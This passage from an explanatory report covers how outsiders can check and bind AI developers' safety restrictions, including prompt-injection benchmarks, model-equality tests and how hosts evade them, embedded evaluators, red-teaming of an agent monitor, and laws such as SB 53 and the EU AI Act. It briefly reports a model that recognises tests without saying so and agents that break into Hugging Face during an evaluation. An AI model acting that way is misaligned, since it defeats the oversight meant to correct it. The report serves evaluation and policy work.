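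The startup Gray Swan compares models on 17 indicators in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One indicator is how well a model resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a 94.3% probability of compromise across 15 attacks for one Nvidia model, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It says it pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It has developed other tests jointly with Nvidia, which is a possible conflict of interest, but the Nvidia model's bad result gives no sign of favoritism.

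A failed test can prove that a restriction doesn't work in the situation tested, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it does work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognized tests at significant rates and didn't always mention this in its written reasoning.

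Counting refusals can't show why a model's behavior changed. If it starts answering questions it used to refuse, the cause could be new weights, a looser filter or a different system prompt.

### Comparing two services

Many companies host open-weight models for customers, and a host may alter a model without telling them. For example, it may store the weights less precisely to save money, which engineers call quantization, or fine-tune the model and weaken its refusals. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect this. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers using a measure of how similar two texts are. In simplified form, the test calculates

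*D* = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them. If the average similarity is 0.6 both within and between the sets, *D* is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If only the similarity between the sets falls, to 0.5, *D* rises to 0.2. The tester then checks whether a *D* that large could easily be due to chance.

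In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released. This doesn't mean that those 11 had weaker restrictions, because quantization or an added watermark can also change the answers. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a real difference across various alterations.

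A dishonest host can evade the test by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a host did this for a random 20% of requests, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest host. The test can also wrongly flag an honest host because different software running the same weights can produce different answers.

Later methods are harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the host can't pick out the test and answer it with the genuine model. The tester collects one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among answers from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026) doesn't need those comparison answers. It calculates how likely the claimed model would have been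 to write each of the service's answers, then counts the suspiciously improbable ones.

When a model's weights are private, testers can still compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three "shadow APIs", which resell access to models. The models that one of them sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different answers to mathematics and science questions than OpenAI's did. A reseller that passes may still be cheating, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

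These methods are suitable for detecting that a host has replaced a whole model, but nearly useless for detecting a narrow restriction. A test that misses a change to 20% of requests has no realistic chance of detecting a change to 0.03% of them. Even Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would look the same on most ordinary prompts. Attestation could identify the software on a server directly, but only if the company offers it.

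### Published prompts and policy trackers

Published system prompts, such as those xAI released after Grok's failures, let outsiders see when the developer adds or removes an instruction. But outsiders can't tell from the published text alone whether it matches the prompt in use. The text also doesn't show the system's filters or the model's weights. Anthropic could have weakened Fable 5's answers with a steering vector without changing the model's system prompt.

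Policy trackers record what companies promise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims, has published a list of developers' safety policies and a comparison of what they have in common, which it updated in December 2025. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades companies on what they disclose. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for explaining how it acquired its training data, although OpenAI's system card named several general sources. Such work can show that a company has changed a promise or never made one, but not whether its systems comply with the promises it has made.

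Someone also has to preserve the old text. Anthropic recorded the change to Fable 5's safeguards in the system card's changelog, but its current description of the safeguards no longer includes the 0.03% estimate, which is still on Willison's blog.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with access to Anthropic's logs could have counted the affected requests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons for letting outsiders work inside AI companies. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that examining only the finished model could not have caught problems such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model.

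In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". The companies then had to agree on terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

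On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, except to a few categories such as customer data, legal advice and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, looks less independent because, according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and the two already run a joint business group.

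On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. They have some reason to, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that was too small.

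OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems. The terms vary between projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares all four.

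| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their safeguards and whether OpenAI would detect it (six people, four months) | To publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
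| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehavior (six weeks) | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's outside assessors have much less access than its employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

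Zvi's main objection is that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check would best reveal a restriction that OpenAI states but doesn't enforce. Some of the work comes close, since Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring more broadly.

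In an earlier project, this kind of access uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehavior. Customers could hardly have found these vulnerabilities from the answers they get, because the system monitors agents that work inside OpenAI.

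## What can bind a developer to keep a restriction?

An evaluator inside an AI company may discover that the company has loosened a restriction, but can't order the company to restore it. That takes a law, a contract or some other arrangement that gives an outsider power over the change. Such an arrangement can forbid the loosening, require the developer to get approval first or to announce and explain the change, or only expose the change afterwards.

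The most detailed rules come from cars and medical devices, whose makers regularly update software that a regulator has already approved.

### A steering update

Before a carmaker sells a new model in Europe, an approval authority checks it against separate regulations on steering, brakes and other systems. A later software update could stop the car from complying with them. In Regulation 156, the UN (2021) therefore set rules for updating a vehicle's software, including its settings. The requirements that the updated software must still meet, such as how a car must steer, are in the other regulations.

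Approved software can carry an identifier called an RXSWIN. *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*, by the testing company UL Solutions, gives the example of steering software, whose identifier begins with "RX79", after UN Regulation 79 on steering, and ends with a software version number. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software behind each identifier, with hashes or similar data that reveal alterations.

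Suppose a car's lane-keeping system switches off when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for too long, and the manufacturer wants to allow more time.

1. The manufacturer assesses whether the update alters a function that the authority approved, and whether the old test results still cover the car.
2. Here they don't, so the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can accept the change, ask for a new test report or refuse.
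3. If the authority extends the approval, the manufacturer gives the steering software a new RXSWIN.
4. The manufacturer tells drivers what the update changes and installs it. If the installation fails, the car goes back to the previous version or into a safe state.

The first step is the weak point because the manufacturer makes that judgment itself. If it decides that the longer time doesn't matter, it doesn't notify anyone and the RXSWIN stays the same. The authority must periodically check such decisions, but it may check only a sample. If it checked one in ten, and a manufacturer had wrongly failed to report five updates, the authority would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of catching at least one. The penalty is severe, however, because the authority can withdraw its approval of the vehicle.

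The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, lists the dates the regulation took effect in the EU in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The regulation has applied to some new vehicle types since July 2022 and to new types generally since July 2024. Since July 2026 it has also applied to new vehicles of older types if the manufacturer updates their approved features after registration.

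### An alarm that may change within limits

A US maker of medical devices normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety. Makers of AI devices want to retrain them often, which could mean a new application each time. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative in *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without applying again.

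The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the tests each must pass, and the benefits and risks. One invented example is hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. The software could easily do this by sounding fewer alarms of any kind, so the plan limits how far its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may fall.

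The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software detects 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a drop of 2 percentage points. If tests show that a retrained version has significantly fewer false alarms and reliably detects more than 93% of emergencies, the maker can release it after updating the label and telling users. A version that detects only 91% falls outside the plan, even if it has far fewer false alarms, and would probably need a new application.

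The comparison is always with the original device, so small losses can't add up over several updates. When an applicant seeks clearance because its device is similar to one already on the market, the statute also requires it to compare its device with the version the FDA authorized, not one changed under a plan.

The maker must also follow the planned method. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but needs a new application because it has to judge the results by a different reference standard. A company also needs a new application if it wants to offer patients skin-lesion software that the FDA authorized for use by healthcare providers. That change would remove a restriction on who may use the software, and the plan didn't consider the new risks.

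The FDA generally treats a device that departs from its change control plan as "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the agency to seek a seizure or a court order against sales. Such a plan could suit an AI restriction with a measurable purpose, like a filter that must catch a certain share of forbidden orders. Writing one for a general-purpose chatbot would be much harder, because its developer can't list everything people will use it for.

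### California's rule on following your own policy

Laws on the most advanced AI models mostly leave the choice of restrictions to the developer. California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million (Mayer Brown, 2025).

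California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification by insiders or outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But SB 53 doesn't specify which requests a model must refuse. It also doesn't require a kill switch or a rigid testing regime, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

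Suppose a developer's framework promises a biology filter on every model it releases. The developer breaks the law if it removes the filter while the promise stands, but it can change the promise first. It then has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, and neither needs approval. The filter may therefore be gone before the public learns why. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and that report could reveal the change sooner.

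SB 53 is stronger against a developer that states a restriction without enforcing it. According to the policy website PolicyRisk, a large developer must not make false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the biology filter stopped working by accident, the developer might not have lied but could still have failed to comply.

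Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. In the earlier invented example, the developer saved $7 million by withdrawing its restriction, so one fine wouldn't have changed its decision. It could also have avoided the fine by properly amending its framework first. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. This protection may matter more than the fine, since employees can see whether a filter is running.

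### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final form closely resembles California's SB 53 in requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by prohibiting a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not have avoided this rule by rewriting its own policy, although a court might have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the rule.

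Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor with access to the company's systems can check whether the promised filter is running, which the public can't learn from reading the framework. But a developer can make an audit against its own framework easier to pass by weakening the framework.

### Three kinds of rule in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, itself bans some uses of AI outright, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from December 2, 2026. If a developer relies on a filter to keep its image generator within the law, changing its own policy doesn't make it legal to remove the filter.

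For "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's standards. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. As with the FDA's plans, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider defined and documented them in advance. But the FDA reviews those plans itself, while the providers of most high-risk AI systems carry out their own assessments. These duties begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

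The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025 the developers of the most capable ones have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. The Act doesn't list the restrictions they must use. A developer could replace a biology filter with another safeguard, or argue that the model is safe without one. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to reject that argument, demand safeguards and in serious cases restrict or recall the model. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no such power.

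Someone other than the developer may also remove the restriction. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a safeguard usually takes far less. The longest fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05% as much text as the models' pretraining. A threshold based on computing power therefore misses the least compute-intensive way to make an open-weight model more dangerous.

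### A promise at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

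The accord's auditors could still expose a loosened restriction if they can look for one and publish what they find. The accord also covers Nvidia, which makes chips as well as models. But a company that left the accord would damage only its reputation, and the threat of that damage was also all that held Anthropic to its promise to pause.

The table compares the main public instruments. The fines in the EU rows are the higher of the two amounts for large companies.

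| Instrument | When a developer wants to loosen a restriction | Who decides | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | Forbids it | Legislators | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue | First bans February 2025 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Requires approval if the change affects approved features | Approval authority, once notified | Loss of approval | In the EU, in stages from July 2022 |
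| FDA change control plans | Allows changes within the plan; others that could significantly affect safety need approval | FDA | Seizure or an order against sales | December 2022 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Requires a new assessment if the modification is substantial | Usually the developer, sometimes an outside body | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | December 2027 and August 2028 |
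| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Requires the developer to keep risks under control | The developer, but the Commission can intervene | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Requires notice and reasons within 30 days | The developer | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires a published framework, as in California | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
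| White House accord | May expose it through an audit | The developer | None | Signed September 2026 |

### Contracts and charters

A developer can also bind itself by private agreement. The firm with the purchasing agent could have its supplier promise to keep the order filter running and give 60 days' notice of any change. If the filter turns out to be a mistake, the two companies can agree to drop it immediately.

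That flexibility is a weakness when the restriction protects people outside the contract. A developer and a drug company could agree to remove a biology filter, and someone at risk from a misused pathogen would have no say. The parties also can't rely on an enormous fine for breach, because US courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages that are out of proportion to the customer's expected loss, and that loss doesn't include harm to the public. A powerful customer may also use a contract to demand fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

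A company's charter is harder to change. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, whose law governs both, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and those suing must generally own at least 2% of the shares together. A broad purpose such as benefiting humanity doesn't settle whether a particular filter should stay. A company could put a specific restriction in its charter, so that removing it would require a shareholder vote, but those shareholders might profit from removing it.

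When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also agreed with Delaware's Attorney General that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. This gives the Attorney General some leverage, although directors can still argue that releasing a model quickly serves the mission.

### Trustees and outside key holders

Anthropic has given the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect a majority of its board. Trustees can weigh new evidence, so they are less likely than a fixed rule to preserve a useless restriction. But they depend on the company for much of their information.

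The trustees also lack a direct veto over Anthropic's safety policy. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust. The trustees could only have advised against dropping the promise to hold back unsafe models, and later elected different directors. Shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. This protects the company against unreasonable trustees, but it also lets enough investors acting together remove the constraint.

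A release key gives an outsider more direct control, but only if the company can't release an update without the outsider's signature. If a release needs any two of three signatures and the outsider holds one key, two employees with the other keys can still approve it. To have a veto, the outsider must hold at least two of the three keys, or the rules must specifically require the outsider's signature.

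The internet's address system has used outside key holders since 2010. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the system, holds ceremonies where volunteers from the internet community help unlock the equipment containing its master signing key. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site normally have to take part. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony because a safe wouldn't open. Two months later, some volunteers sent in their physical keys because the pandemic prevented most travel, and ICANN produced nine months' worth of signatures instead of the usual three.

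ICANN could manage these delays because it signs in advance on a regular schedule. An AI developer might need to repair a filter within an hour, so it could require the outsider's signature only for releases that loosen a restriction. It is easy to tell whether a change loosens a spending cap, but a retrained filter may be stricter on some requests and looser on others, so the outsider would have to test it before signing.

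### Leaving room to correct mistakes

Rules that bind a developer more firmly to a restriction also make a faulty restriction slower to correct. Under rules like SB 53's, DJI could have withdrawn its faulty no-fly update for Washington immediately and explained later. Under a system like Regulation 156, it would probably have needed the authority's approval first, if the no-fly zone had been an approved feature. A ban written into law would have taken longest to correct, because the legislature would have had to amend it.

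A restriction can have an expiry date, so that a useless one lapses after, say, three years unless someone renews it. But a good one can also lapse, because nobody got round to renewing it or because a rival had just released a product without it. For a restriction that prevents severe harm, it is safer to put the expiry date on the permission to loosen it. Regulation 156 also puts a time limit on a permission, since a manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process that lasts at most three years. Vehicles already approved keep their approval when the certificate expires.

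Emergency exceptions cover cases that can't wait. If a pipe bursts in the firm's office on a Saturday night, a manager could raise the purchasing agent's cap to $5,000 for 24 hours to buy a pump. The payment program would record the reason, notify the outside key holder and automatically restore the $100 limit. DJI could have used something similar for rescue teams. But a manager who declared an emergency every weekend would in effect remove the cap, so the rules should also limit how often anyone can use the exception.

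Another possibility is to let the developer loosen a restriction only after a public delay. SB 53 allows 30 days for an explanation after the change, whereas a delay would put the 30 days before it. Let *q* be the chance that the restriction is a mistake, *c* the daily cost of keeping a mistaken restriction, and *D* the length of the delay in days. If the restriction is useful, removing it causes harm *H*, and *r* is the chance that objections during the delay prevent the removal. The delay is worthwhile on average if

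(1 − *q*)*rH* > *qcD*.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a restriction is a mistake, and keeping a mistaken one costs $100,000 a day. A 30-day delay before removing it has an expected cost of 0.7 × $100,000 × 30 = $2.1 million. If objections would stop half of the harmful removals (*r* = 0.5), and a harmful removal does *H* dollars of damage, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.5 × *H*, so the delay is worthwhile if *H* is more than $14 million. That would justify a delay for most restrictions on biological weapons, but not for a filter that blocks rude jokes. The delay has no benefit if nobody has the power to act on an objection, and reputation alone may not make *r* large.

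The delay should apply only to changes that loosen a restriction, or it will hold up repairs as well. Compound, a blockchain lending service, required every change to its code to go through a process lasting about a week. In September 2021, an update contained a bug that let some users claim tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens they weren't owed. The developers found the bug quickly, but nobody had the authority to stop the payments, and the fix had to go through the same process as any other change.
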